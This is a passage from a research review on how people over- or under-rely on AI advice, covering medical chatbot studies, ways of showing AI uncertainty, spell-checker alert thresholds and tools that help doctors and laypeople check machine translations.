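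In *What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026), 81 people read short descriptions of symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence. They then heard a synthetic voice recommend a diagnosis and could change their answer. The researchers scripted the recommendations so that half confirmed the person's choice and half contradicted it. People switched in 45.7% of cases when the voice contradicted them and in 1.2% when it agreed. Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no significant difference.

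Röthlingshöfer and colleagues conclude that the direction of the advice, rather than its accuracy, drives people's decisions. Their experiment can't show that accuracy doesn't matter, because the researchers, who are not medical professionals, built the cases from an artificial dataset and did not score any option as correct. The 45.7% is the share of diagnoses that people switched after contradicting advice, and it would be a wrong-acceptance rate only if all of that advice had been wrong. The experiment did show that a few spoken sentences were enough to make people abandon nearly half of their diagnoses when they had no way to know whether the advice was any good.

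They also found that agreement raised confidence by almost a point on a seven-point scale, while contradiction lowered it by only 0.09, which they interpreted as confirmation bias. The fall is small partly because it averages two groups. People who kept their diagnosis after a contradiction lost 0.36 points, while people who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one. Those who kept their diagnosis were presumably the ones who trusted the voice least, which would help explain why their confidence fell so little.

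The rise in confidence after agreement is the more worrying finding for the person with chest pain. If they already suspect a strained muscle and the chatbot agrees, they will feel surer and may not call anyone. The chatbot may also have agreed because they told it what they suspected. *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* reports a simulation with six language models in which diagnostic accuracy fell markedly when the simulated patient brought a biased view of the illness to the conversation. A chatbot led to a diagnosis this way provides no independent evidence for it, much like one that has been told another adviser's opinion.

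### Conversations that go wrong without planted errors

All of these experiments on the public used advice prepared in advance. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) tested real conversations instead. It gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios to imagine facing at home, and asked what conditions might be involved and what to do, on a scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Some talked to GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly web searches and their own knowledge.

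When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models' answers included a relevant condition 94.9% of the time, compared with 66% to 73% in conversations with people. Chatbot users named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of their final answers, and the control group did better. Chatbot users chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2% of cases, about the same as the control group. All the groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

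Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that in 16 of them the user's opening message left out information that the model needed. People later left relevant conditions out of their answers, although the chatbot had mentioned them. At most about half of the conversations that contained a right suggestion led to a right answer. This looks more like under-reliance than deference, and it qualifies the findings of the planted-error experiments, where people usually have one suggestion to accept or reject.

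But people were only slightly better than chance at choosing among the chatbots' suggestions. The chatbots mentioned an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. People listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct. If they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random, about 34% would have been correct. They dropped good suggestions almost as readily as bad ones, as users do when they have to choose among several suggestions they cannot verify.

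A few people found ways to check the chatbot's advice. One held back some details of the scenario and later used them to test the conditions the chatbot suggested. Others judged the advice by how the chatbot sounded, including one who explained that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The three models in the study are now well behind the best ones, and a newer chatbot may be better at asking for details that people leave out. Two people in the study sent very similar messages describing the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that can kill within hours. The chatbot told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room, and neither saw the other's reply.

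## Experiments on showing uncertainty to users

A sign that the system is unsure could protect a user from dangerous advice, such as advice to lie down in a dark room when the user has a bleed around the brain. Developers can express doubt as a percentage or in words, warn that any answer may be wrong, highlight doubtful passages, or have the system decline to answer.

Showing uncertainty can reduce how often people accept wrong suggestions by making them more cautious, but they will then reject more right suggestions too. It improves discrimination only if people become more cautious about wrong suggestions than about right ones. Good calibration isn't enough for that. If 80% of corrections are right, labeling every correction "80%" is well calibrated but doesn't help users tell which ones to reject.

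### Numerical confidence

A confidence percentage next to each suggestion should let users accept those above their threshold and refuse the rest. *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* (Zhang, Liao and Bellamy, 2020) tested this on 72 online workers. The workers read profiles from 1994 US census data and predicted whether each person earned more than $50,000 a year, with help from an AI model that was right about 84% of the time. They gained 5 cents for a correct final answer and lost 2 for a wrong one. Some workers saw the model's confidence as a frequency, such as correct 7 times out of 10 for similar people, and the researchers checked that these figures matched the model's record.

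The workers relied on the model more when its confidence was high, as intended, but this did not make their final predictions more accurate. Poelitz and colleagues attribute the lack of improvement to the same profiles being hard for both people and the model.

The task also limited how much showing the model's confidence could help. On a yes-or-no question, a model's confidence in its answer never falls below 50%. If it is 60% sure that someone earns more than $50,000, a worker who rejects its answer has to give the opposite one, which is right only 40% of the time. The display therefore helps only workers who would be right more than 60% of the time on such profiles by themselves. The engineer, by contrast, can refuse a doubtful correction and leave the sentence as it was, and the person with chest pain can call a doctor.

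Zhang and colleagues chose a task on which people and the model did about equally well, because earlier results had been hard to interpret. In an experiment by Lai and Tan on detecting deception, people alone were right 51% of the time and the AI 87%. Showing people the AI's predictions, accuracy or explanations improved their decisions, but Zhang and colleagues point out that it made them accept more of the AI's answers, both right and wrong. Because the AI was so much more accurate than they were, people could make better decisions by accepting its answers more often, without distinguishing the right ones from the wrong ones.

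In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) had 208 people read eight claims. Each claim came with an AI system's verdict of true or false, its certainty as a percentage, and two documents that participants could open. The percentage carried no information about whether the verdict was correct, because the researchers selected the claims so that the system was right half the time, whether its certainty was high or low. Participants could use the verdict or say that the claim needed more research.

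Participants used 62.6% of the high-certainty verdicts and 46.5% of the low-certainty ones, so a meaningless certainty percentage changed how often they used a verdict by 16 points. They still used 73.4% of the right verdicts and only 35.7% of the wrong ones. The certainty percentages cannot explain that difference, but the documents probably can, since 64% of participants opened both documents for every claim. Someone who couldn't read the documents would have had little except the misleading percentage to judge a verdict by.

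The percentages were also easy to misread. The researchers calculated certainty from how evenly the model's probability was spread between the two verdicts, so the figure was not the chance that the verdict was right. For example, the system judged a claim about windmills to be false with 31% certainty. A user who took this as a probability would conclude that the claim was more likely true than false.

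People can learn to discount an inaccurate confidence percentage if they see how often the system is right, but users who cannot verify its suggestions rarely see this. According to Poelitz and colleagues, Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that observed accuracy affected acceptance more than stated confidence did.

### Hedged wording

A hedge puts the doubt in the answer itself, where readers are less likely to overlook it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on 4% of answers beginning "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those beginning "I'm pretty sure it's", 68% of those beginning "I'm fairly sure it's" and 96% of those beginning "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of 4, which suggests about 25 judgements per phrase, so the difference between "pretty sure" and "fairly sure" may be only four people. People also relied on 68% of answers beginning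 with the neutral phrase "I would answer it's", so they seem to treat an answer with no stated doubt as a fairly confident one.

These figures show that wording can change reliance, but they combine reliance on right answers with reliance on wrong ones. Kim and colleagues measured the two separately in an experiment published in 2024. They asked 404 Americans eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources they liked. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, which the researchers had adapted from real chatbot answers and which were right half the time. For some participants, half of the answers began with a hedge, phrased either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonally ("It's unclear, but..."). The hedges did not depend on whether the answer was right, so they gave no information about accuracy either.

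The table shows how often people's final answers matched the AI's, as estimated by the researchers' statistical model. The last row is for people who never saw the AI's answers.

| Group and answer | Matched right answers | Matched wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 88.5% | 67.0% |
| First-person group, unhedged answer | 92.2% | 56.4% |
| First-person group, hedged answer | 89.2% | 48.0% |
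| Impersonal group, unhedged answer | 94.8% | 67.2% |
| Impersonal group, hedged answer | 83.1% | 52.0% |
| No AI | 77.9% | 35.3% |

In both groups that saw hedges, a hedge reduced acceptance of wrong answers more than acceptance of right ones. Overall accuracy was 73% in the group that saw first-person hedges and 64% in the group that saw none, a statistically significant difference, although Poelitz and colleagues cite this experiment as one in which hedging did not improve accuracy. The separate figures for right and wrong answers come from an exploratory analysis and are less certain.

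Even a hedge that doesn't help people identify wrong answers can prompt them to check. In the first-person group, participants reported searching the internet themselves for 34% of hedged answers and 23% of unhedged ones. Searching worked well for these questions, as people without the AI searched for almost all of them and got 74% right. The same hedge would help the doctor with the Chinese discharge sheet much less, because the doctor would doubt good and bad translations equally.

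Poelitz and colleagues varied how closely the hedges matched the AI model's errors. They showed 210 people recorded exchanges in which the model placed puzzle pieces by following a person's instructions, and asked the participants what they would do after each move. The model chose the right piece only 36% of the time.

| What people saw | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
|---|---|---|
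| The model's original message | 79% | 78% |
| Message with a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| Description, with hedges on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| Description, with hedges based on the model's own uncertainty | 60% | 50% |
| Original message and a view of the board | 65% | 30% |

The description expressed no doubt, but it raised discrimination from about 1 point to 21 because people could compare the piece described with the one requested. This fits Fok and Weld's view that information helps when it lets people verify an answer. Hedges placed only on wrong moves raised discrimination to 37 points, about as much as seeing the board did. The researchers used the correct answers to place these hedges, so no real system could place them as well.

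The hedges based on the model's own uncertainty did little to identify errors. Of the moves they marked, 69% were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves. Discrimination fell to 10 points, although the difference from the description alone was not statistically significant. People accepted 49% of the right moves with one of these hedges, compared with 87% of the same moves without it. They also accepted slightly more of the errors without a hedge, 62% instead of 56%. That difference could easily be chance, but a missing hedge may well reassure people who have learned to expect one.

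Ordinary chatbots often leave out doubts that their developers could make them express. In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) studied the gap between a model's confidence in its answers and users' confidence in them. According to Blanchard and colleagues, rewording explanations to match the model's internal confidence brought users' confidence closer to the model's accuracy. This should help users choose among answers if the internal confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. It was not in the puzzle experiment, where the model's stated beliefs identified its mistakes no better than chance on the moves that people judged.

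### General warnings and highlighted passages

A general warning is the same for every suggestion, so it can reduce wrong acceptances only by making users more careful, while a highlight can, in principle, show them where to be careful. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared the two in an experiment with 400 online workers, who answered two difficult logic questions from the American law-school admission test and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice written mostly by GPT-4o, and then answered again.

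One group saw plain advice, and a second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. A third saw the advice with red and pink highlights on words the model was uncertain about. The fourth received an "implicit answer", which gave reasons for an option without naming it. The table gives the results for the logic questions, as shares of the cases in which the advice differed from a person's first answer.

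| Form of advice | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 10 points |
| With a reminder to verify | 71% | 44% | 27 points |
| With highlights | 52% | 38% | 14 points |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 37% | 21 points |

Bo and colleagues conclude that such measures generally reduce reliance without making it more appropriate, except for the reminder on logic questions. Their data support that conclusion only loosely. Discrimination was higher with all three measures than with plain advice. Each group also saw only about 100 pieces of right advice and 100 of wrong advice on these questions, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest improvement.

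For the same reason, the reminder's apparent benefit may be due to chance. The effect was barely statistically significant, the researchers made several comparisons, and the effect did not appear again with the jars. If it is real, the reminder must have led people to reread the argument, which can help with a logic question because everything needed to check the answer is on the page.

Warnings have been less effective in other experiments. Blanchard and colleagues describe an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues in which the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how often medical students took its diagnostic advice. In another, by Spearing and colleagues, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims. Bo and colleagues acknowledge that users may also stop noticing a warning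 that appears every time. A ten-minute experiment would not show this effect.

The highlights had a different weakness, because word probabilities don't reliably show whether a claim is true. A word was marked in pink if the model had given it a probability below about 61%, and in red below about 37%. A word can have a low probability merely because several synonyms would do, and a false conclusion can be made up of highly probable words. Highlighting made participants rate the advice as less accurate and less helpful. In the highlight group, confidence on the logic questions also rose more when participants were wrong about whether to follow the advice than when they were right. Bo and colleagues note that highlights had reduced over-reliance in earlier work on information search, where users can look up a marked fact.

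### Caution when most suggestions are right

In nearly all of these experiments, at least half of the AI's answers were wrong, which makes general caution look more useful than it would be with a more accurate tool. Suppose highlighting always lowered acceptance by as much as it did on the logic questions, by 14 percentage points for right suggestions and 18 for wrong ones. If 50 of 100 suggestions were wrong, users would reject 7 more right ones and 9 more wrong ones. If only 5 were wrong, they would reject about 13 more right ones and only about 1 more wrong one.

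That would be worthwhile only if a wrong suggestion did about 15 times as much harm as a right one did good. It might make sense for the mistranslated dose, where the assumed ratio was 30, but not for the engineer's grammar, where it was 3. These ratios are rough, partly because the fall in acceptance of right advice was not statistically significant.

People's ability to tell correct AI output from incorrect improved most clearly when researchers hedged the outputs they knew were wrong, and when people who could check the output were given prompts or descriptions. The doctor doesn't know the answers and can't check them, so a display would have to rely on the model being less confident when it is wrong.

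### Where a checker sets its alarm

Spelling and grammar checkers usually show uncertainty only by marking a word or leaving it alone. The developer chooses how likely an error must be before the program marks it. Lowering this threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms.

In *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021) had 47 people correct two easy and two difficult passages with a simulated spell-checker that highlighted words in red without proposing replacements. The sensitive setting missed no misspellings but raised 9 false alarms in an easy passage and 12 in a difficult one. The stricter setting raised 3 and 5 false alarms and missed 6 and 7 misspellings, so the checker made the same total number of errors at both settings.

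On the easy passage, the better editors left 30% fewer errors with the sensitive setting than with the strict one, while the weaker editors did better with the strict setting. On difficult passages, the weaker editors did better with the sensitive setting, and the setting made almost no difference to the better editors.

These patterns are tentative because "better" here meant leaving fewer errors in the same four passages. When Gadala and colleagues measured ability with a separate dictation test, the effect of the setting did not depend significantly on ability within either the easy or the difficult passages. But the interaction between ability and setting differed significantly between the two levels of difficulty, which is some evidence that no single threshold suits everyone.

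The dictation test also produced a result much like Galletta's. Good spellers left 23 misspellings uncorrected across the four passages, compared with 36 for poor spellers, but the two groups turned about the same number of correct words into misspellings (7.3 and 7.6). Each person saw 29 false alarms, so at most about a quarter of the false alarms led to a misspelling. A checker that offers a replacement, as Word does, might lead to more, because the user only has to click to accept it.

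Letting users choose their own setting may not solve the problem, because people who cannot see which errors remain have little basis for choosing. Of the 35 people who preferred one setting, the number who chose the one they had done better with was no higher than chance would predict, and good spellers chose no better than poor ones.

### Deciding before seeing the suggestion

Researchers use the term "cognitive forcing" for designs that make people think before they can accept an AI's answer, often by having them answer first. Someone who has already reached an answer will notice if the AI's answer is different and may look for the reason. This works less well for people whose own answer is little better than a guess, because they will disagree with correct suggestions for no good reason.

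*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports an experiment in which people answered first, then saw an AI's prediction and finally its explanation. Participants knew that the AI had been right about 76% of the time. Their own accuracy was 49.8% after they saw its prediction and 48.8% after they saw the explanation, so they would probably have done far better by copying it. Each additional point of initial confidence reduced their odds of adopting a conflicting answer by about 42%.

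This looks like serious under-reliance, but the experiment was small, with about 27 participants, judging by its test statistics. It also had no comparison group that saw the prediction straight away, so it can't show that answering first caused the problem. Xu and colleagues did vary the order in their skin-disease experiment, and the doctors deferred less when they formed an opinion first.

The implicit answers that Bo and colleagues tested are another form of cognitive forcing. For the jars, people saw the steps of a calculation but had to work out the final number themselves. The researchers counted advice as right if it was closer to the truth than the person's first estimate. The share of people who moved at all towards right advice fell from 91% with plain advice to 67% with implicit answers. For wrong advice, it fell from 85% to 57%. People's ability to tell right advice from wrong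 barely changed, and many probably skipped the arithmetic.

They also spent nearly twice as long on the advice, relative to their first attempt, as people who saw plain advice. A user who chose an AI tool to save time may not accept this delay. Even having to answer before seeing the advice takes effort that most tools don't require.

### Declining to answer

Unlike a label, abstention removes doubtful suggestions before the user can accept them. If the grammar checker withheld its 40 weaker suggestions, the engineer could accept the other 60 and get the same +48 as with good labels, without having to interpret a percentage. The wrong-acceptance rate for the suggestions shown would still be 100%, but only 3 errors would reach the report instead of 20.

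The disadvantage is that the developer has to choose one threshold for everyone, including users who would want the weaker suggestions too because errors do them little harm.

An AI that sometimes abstains may also change how people treat the advice it does give. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 455 people who made eight personal finance decisions, answering each one before they saw any advice. One group always received advice. The other group knew that the AI would advise only when it judged that its advice would help, and saw "No advice available" on two decisions. The researchers compared how often the groups accepted advice on the last two decisions.

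Among the roughly 30% of users who rated their own financial skills highest, 53.3% of answers changed to match the advice when the AI had sometimes abstained, compared with 38.2% when it had always advised. Among the other users, the share was 68.1% with abstention and 73.4% without. That fall was not statistically significant, but the difference between the two groups was.

Wolczynski and colleagues attribute the rise among self-rated experts to mental effort, since weighing advice against a confident opinion every time is tiring. These users reported less effort with the abstaining system (2.14 versus 2.64 on a five-point scale). But the researchers estimate that the reduced effort accounted for only about 2 points of the 15-point difference in acceptance, which leaves most of it unexplained.

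The experiment cannot show whether abstention changes how often users accept wrong advice, because the advice was always sound and the researchers chose at random when to withhold it. It suggests that abstention may lead people who don't consider themselves experts to reject good advice slightly more often. In a real system, those extra rejections would have to be weighed against the wrong advice that abstention keeps from users.

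One way to score abstention is to take the questions a model doesn't answer correctly and measure how often it gives a wrong answer instead of declining. A rate of 60% would not mean that 60% of the model's answers were wrong, because the measure leaves out the correct ones.

An invented example shows how much this rate can differ from the share of wrong answers a user receives. One model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly, guesses wrongly on 12 and declines 8, so its rate is 60% (12 of 20). Another answers 40 correctly, guesses wrongly on 6 and declines 54, so its rate is 10% (6 of 60). Yet 13% of each model's answers are wrong (12 of 92 and 6 of 46), and the first model gives twice as many right ones. If the first model also declined 10 of the 12 questions it got wrong, only 2 of its 82 answers would be wrong, and even the doctor with a 97% threshold could accept them all.

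## Experiments on tools for checking a translation

A doctor who can't read Chinese can still use a tool to check a discharge sheet translated into Chinese. Some tools assess the translation, for example by giving it a score or marking doubtful words in colour. Others translate the Chinese back into English so the doctor can compare it with the original.

### One sentence through four tools

Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation*, showed doctors real discharge instructions with Chinese versions from Google Translate. According to one sentence, the patient was in the hospital because they "had a loss of consciousness after getting an IV placed". An IV is a thin tube that stays in a vein, but Google Translate translated it as "intravenous injection".

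Quality estimation scores a translation without a human translation to compare it with. Developers train a program on translations that people have rated, and it learns to predict the rating from the original and the translation. The program in this experiment gave scores from −1 to 1. Because raw scores are hard to interpret, Mehandru and colleagues converted them into three labels, setting the cut-off points using a bilingual doctor's judgements of 125 other sentences. The IV sentence received the best label, which described its meaning as consistent with the original. Translations scoring above 0.101 received this label and those scoring below 0.072 received the worst, so a small difference in score could move a translation between the best and worst labels.

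Error highlights come from similar programs that also predict which words are wrong and how serious each error is. For the IV sentence, such a program might colour the four characters that mean "intravenous injection". The doctor would learn that something was wrong there, but not what the characters mean.

Backtranslation uses a translation program to turn the Chinese back into English. Google Translate returned "You are in the hospital because you lose consciousness after the vein injection." The doctor can see from this that the translation changed the tube to an injection, which might make the patient think they had reacted to a drug.

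A question table breaks this comparison into parts. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *AskQE*, build one as follows:

1. A language model lists the separate facts in the English sentence, and a second program discards any that contradict it.
2. A language model writes questions about the sentence, using the remaining facts as a guide.
3. The same model answers each question twice, once from the original and once from the backtranslation.
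4. Another step compares each pair of answers.

For the IV sentence, the result might look like this.

| Question | Answer from the original | Answer from the backtranslation |
|---|---|---|
| What happened to the patient? | Loss of consciousness | Loss of consciousness |
| What happened just before that? | Placement of an IV | A vein injection |

The doctor can ignore the first row and think about the second. But the table can show only errors that are still visible in the backtranslation.

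### Errors that disappear or appear on the way back

*INVAR-Agri* (Oksanen, 2026) cites early work in which a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" was translated back into perfect English. A word-for-word translation of an idiom may mean nothing to a foreign reader, but translating it back word for word can restore the original.

A program can also repair an error, and so hide it, because it has learned what people usually write. Oksanen tested this by planting errors in translations of farm machinery manuals into 24 languages. Some errors changed "must" to "should", which makes a safety requirement sound optional. After training on other manuals from the same manufacturer, a small language model hid many errors it had previously revealed, especially these weakened requirements. Its translation-quality scores rose at the same time.

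The likely reason is that manuals share much of their text. In the two test manuals, 69% and 42% of the passages appeared word for word in the training manuals, so the model could reproduce the familiar English whatever the translation contained. A general translation program might do the same with standard medical phrases. *AskQE* takes the more optimistic view that a good translation program is unlikely to hide errors and will at worst add new ones, making users too cautious. Oksanen's result is a counterexample, though it comes from a small model and unusually repetitive material.

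Backtranslation can also introduce errors. In the IV example, the English puts "lose" consciousness in the present tense, but the Chinese contains a particle that marks the event as completed, so the mistake arose in the translation back into English. *SemMT* (2020) reports that in round trips between English and Chinese, excluding 148 mistranslations involving plurals, 87 errors arose in the translation into Chinese and 30 only in the translation back. Someone who blamed the Chinese for all 117 errors would have been wrong about a quarter of the time. Current programs make fewer errors in both directions, but the user still can't see which direction an error came from.

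*Can We Triage LLM Translation Errors in Classical Texts Without Human References?* (2026) tested automatic checking on 3,000 English translations from Pali, the language of early Buddhist scriptures. The test flagged the 600 translations whose backtranslations differed most from the original wording. This caught 139 major errors, or 67% of the total, and missed about 68. More than three-quarters of the flagged translations had no major error. A simpler score that used no backtranslation caught slightly more major errors, 147.

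### More confidence, but no better translations

An early experiment suggested that backtranslation raises users' confidence in a translation without improving its quality. In *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality*, Zouhar, Novák and colleagues (2021) asked 52 English speakers to write messages for web forms, such as a special request to a hotel, which a program translated into Czech or Estonian. Participants could reword their English as often as they liked. For each message they saw a different combination of aids: a backtranslation, red highlights on English words likely to cause errors, and suggested paraphrases. They rated their confidence in the final translation from 1 to 5, and native speakers later graded it.

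Backtranslation raised confidence by 0.6 points without significantly changing the quality of the translations. Some people found better wording. In "I teach my son English", "English" was translated as the Czech word for "Englishman" until the user changed it to "English language". But another user replaced "has expired" with "out of date" and got a worse translation, which used a Czech expression meaning "got obsolete".

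The extra confidence may have been justified. The translations were mostly good, averaging 4.19 out of 5. When backtranslation was the only aid, confidence averaged 4.15 and quality 4.24, so people's average confidence roughly matched the quality of the translations. But they were poor at telling good translations from bad ones. Across all the combinations of aids, the correlation between confidence and quality was only 0.14. Speed may also have influenced people, because they were as confident in a fast Czech system as in a slower one that translated better.

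The translations were already so good that a checking tool had little to improve. The experiment also measured how well people could reword a message, which is harder than deciding whether to send it. For example, a doctor who recognises a bad translation can call an interpreter without knowing how to fix the translation.

### Doctors deciding what to give a patient

Mehandru and colleagues studied 65 doctors who knew no Chinese. Each doctor read 28 sentences from six sets of discharge instructions and decided, for each sentence, whether to give its Chinese translation to a patient who read only Chinese. The doctors then judged the same sentences again, 30 of them with quality labels and 35 with backtranslations. Bilingual doctors had rated 15 of the translations adequate and 13 inadequate, and had judged that nine posed at least a moderate clinical risk.

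The main measure was confidence-weighted accuracy, which adds a doctor's confidence for each right decision and subtracts it for each wrong one. It runs from −100, for someone who is always wrong and always certain, to 100. The labels raised it from 11.2 to 19.6, a statistically significant gain. Backtranslation raised it from 7.9 to 8.6, which was not significant.

The labels did not reliably identify risky translations, though. Of the nine, only two received the worst label. Five received the middle label, which indicated to doctors that the Chinese kept most of the meaning, and two received the best. Mehandru and colleagues give separate results for six of the nine.

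| What the instruction was about | Clinical risk of the translation | Refused it, with backtranslation | Refused it, with quality label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs for epilepsy | Life-threatening | 97% | 80% |
| Doses of two antibiotics | High | 94% | 53% |
| Surgeons draining a knee | High | 91% | 37% |
| Drinking enough fluids | Moderate | 89% | 40% |
| The cause of a fainting episode | Moderate | 80% | 23% |
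| Not drinking or driving on a painkiller | Moderate | 71% | 43% |

On average, doctors accepted these six translations 13% of the time with a backtranslation and 54% with a label. The six may not be typical of all nine, but the backtranslation group also did better on the risky sentences overall.

Backtranslation didn't raise the overall score because doctors who used it did worse than the label group on adequate translations. They were probably more suspicious in general, since a clumsy backtranslation can make a good translation look bad. Whether this suspicion is worthwhile depends on how harmful and common errors are, as it does with the caution that warnings produce. Mehandru and colleagues deliberately chose sentences that were likely to go wrong, which favours the more suspicious group.

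The labels' advantage may be slightly overstated, because doctors saw every sentence twice and no control group decided twice without help. But the backtranslation group's small gain suggests that a second look alone helps little. The doctors also had to assume that an interpreter had already gone through the instructions with the patient, which makes a bad translation less dangerous than for someone with only the sheet.

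The doctors most often said they wanted a simple indication of whether the translation was correct, with an explanation of where the errors were and medically relevant error categories. This is more like an improved label than a backtranslation.

### Sharing COVID-19 advice with a neighbour

Ki and colleagues compared more kinds of help in an experiment with 73 English speakers. They imagined reading official COVID-19 guidance and decided whether its Spanish translation was safe to share with a neighbour or needed a bilingual person's review. The participants judged each of 20 sentences, half of them safe to share, before and after receiving help. One participant failed the attention checks, which left 18 in each of four groups. Each group saw either error highlights, a short explanation from the language model Llama 3, a backtranslation or a question table.

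Over-reliance here means the share of all decisions that went from right to wrong after the help, and under-reliance the share that stayed wrong.

| Help | Correct before | Correct after | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error highlights | 59.3% | 64.7% | 10.0% | 25.6% |
| Model explanation | 63.4% | 69.3% | 13.3% | 18.1% |
| Backtranslation | 60.3% | 71.6% | 7.2% | 21.1% |
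| Question table | 65.9% | 76.5% | 7.8% | 15.3% |

The question-table group had the highest final score partly because it had the highest starting score. Backtranslation produced the largest gain, 11.3 percentage points, compared with 10.6 for tables, 5.9 for explanations and 5.4 for highlights. All the gains except the one from highlights were statistically significant. The final scores for tables and backtranslation did not differ significantly, so the experiment does not establish that tables are better.

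The under-reliance figures include people who did what the tool suggested, so they don't measure how often people rejected good advice. If the highlighting program missed an error, users saw a message that the AI had detected none. Anyone who then shared the bad translation counted as under-reliant.

It is more informative to separate the good translations from the bad ones. The first row combines everyone's decisions before they received help.

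| Help | Good translations shared | Bad translations shared | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 73% | 49% | 24 points |
| Error highlights | 75% | 45% | 30 points |
| Model explanation | 71% | 32% | 39 points |
| Backtranslation | 81% | 38% | 43 points |
| Question table | 85% | 31% | 54 points |

Explanations reduced the rate at which people accepted bad translations almost as much as tables did, but people with explanations also held back more good translations. In Ki and colleagues' counts, people corrected 69 wrong decisions with explanations and 68 each with backtranslations and tables. They abandoned 48 right decisions with explanations, compared with 26 with backtranslations and 28 with tables. Those 48 cases count as over-reliance on the explanation, and most of them (31) were needless distrust of the translation, in which the person had rightly decided to share it and then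 changed their mind.

This helps explain why people liked the explanations. They rated the explanations 4.39 out of 5 for helpfulness, the same as backtranslations and tables, and 4.11 for whether they would use them again, which fell between the scores for the other two. The explanations did correct many mistakes, and people who didn't know Spanish couldn't tell which of their correct decisions they had abandoned. One participant wrote that the explanation "gave me the answers".

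### Why comparing worked better than a verdict

Someone who receives a wrong verdict on a Spanish sentence has nothing to check it against, but they can use what they know about the subject to compare two English texts or answers. One participant said the table helped when one answer described something as mild and the other as severe, a difference anyone can recognise as important in medical advice. This fits Fok and Weld's argument about verification.

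Highlights did badly for the same reason. They appeared on the Spanish words, and one participant called them useless because they did not show what those words meant. Participants also rated highlights the highest for mental burden, at 4.94 out of 7, compared with about 4 for everything else.

The comparison may understate how useful verdicts can be. The explanations came from a 2024 model, and Ki and colleagues do not report how often the explanations were right. A newer model that judged Spanish more accurately would cause fewer false alarms, and people might then do better by following its verdicts than by comparing texts themselves.

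Backtranslation, on the other hand, had an advantage that users rarely get, because the program doing the checking had not made the errors. A language model had inserted errors into human translations in Spanish, and Google Translate then translated the altered sentences back into English. Someone who reverses a translation usually uses the program that produced it, which makes the check less independent. The check can still be useful, though, since Mehandru and colleagues used Google Translate in both directions and backtranslation exposed most of the dangerous errors they list.

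The two experiments had different results for good translations. People in the Spanish experiment became more willing to share them after seeing a backtranslation, whereas doctors with backtranslations judged good Chinese translations less accurately than doctors with labels did. One likely reason is that the Spanish was translated back into fairly accurate English, while the Chinese backtranslations sometimes contained phrases like "the vein injection", which gave doctors a reason to doubt good translations.

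Question tables may also work less well on real errors than on planted ones. In the *AskQE* paper, Ki and colleagues score each translation by how closely the two sets of answers match, with 1 meaning identical. Translations with planted spelling mistakes scored 0.815 on average, and those with planted changes of meaning scored 0.496. The gap was much smaller for real biomedical translations, which scored 0.736 when they had no error and 0.688 when they had a critical one. A table that looks much the same for good and bad translations would not help anyone choose between them.

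The paper also reports a simulation in which a computer accepted or rejected each of those biomedical translations according to its score. Decisions based on the question method were correct 75.8% of the time, compared with 68.9% for the best of the established quality scores. But a cruder rule, which rejected a translation only if more than five answers differed, was correct 74.2% of the time. Translations had only 3.4 questions on average, so that rule must have accepted nearly all of them. Using the question method's score was therefore only slightly better than accepting every translation.

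### Why bad translations stayed harder to judge

With backtranslations, people decided correctly on 81% of the good translations and 62% of the bad ones. With tables, the figures were 85% and 69%. People did better on the good translations partly because they were inclined to share, which is the right decision only when a translation is good. Before receiving any help, they were willing to share about 61% of all the translations.

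To detect a bad translation, people also have to notice something small. A good translation, when translated back, usually has much the same words as the original, so there is little to puzzle over. A bad one may look almost the same, with one word changed or missing in the middle of a sentence about quarantine. One participant who used a question table mentioned having overlooked "small but seriously important words".

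Longer texts make this harder. In the experiment by Mao and colleagues, readers failed to reward the more faithful version of passages from Marcus Aurelius. Sentences in those passages averaged 72 words, compared with 15 in the simple stories. A question table could help with such sentences by directing attention to one fact at a time, but the sentences in the Spanish experiment were too short to test this.

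The correct verdicts were also less clear for bad translations. Five bilingual people who judged each sentence beforehand agreed unanimously about the good ones, but their average agreement about the bad ones was 80%. One of the ten bad translations only changed the strength of a description, for example from "small" to "very small". Someone who shared it may reasonably have thought that the difference didn't matter to a neighbour.

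### Checking without an English original

Like the museum visitors whom Xiao and colleagues studied, the patient who receives the Chinese sheet can read the translation but not the original, the reverse of the doctor's problem. Backtranslation would only produce more English. Ki and colleagues note that it would not suit such readers, and that explanations would have to be in the reader's language. Highlights become more useful, because the patient can at least read the marked words.

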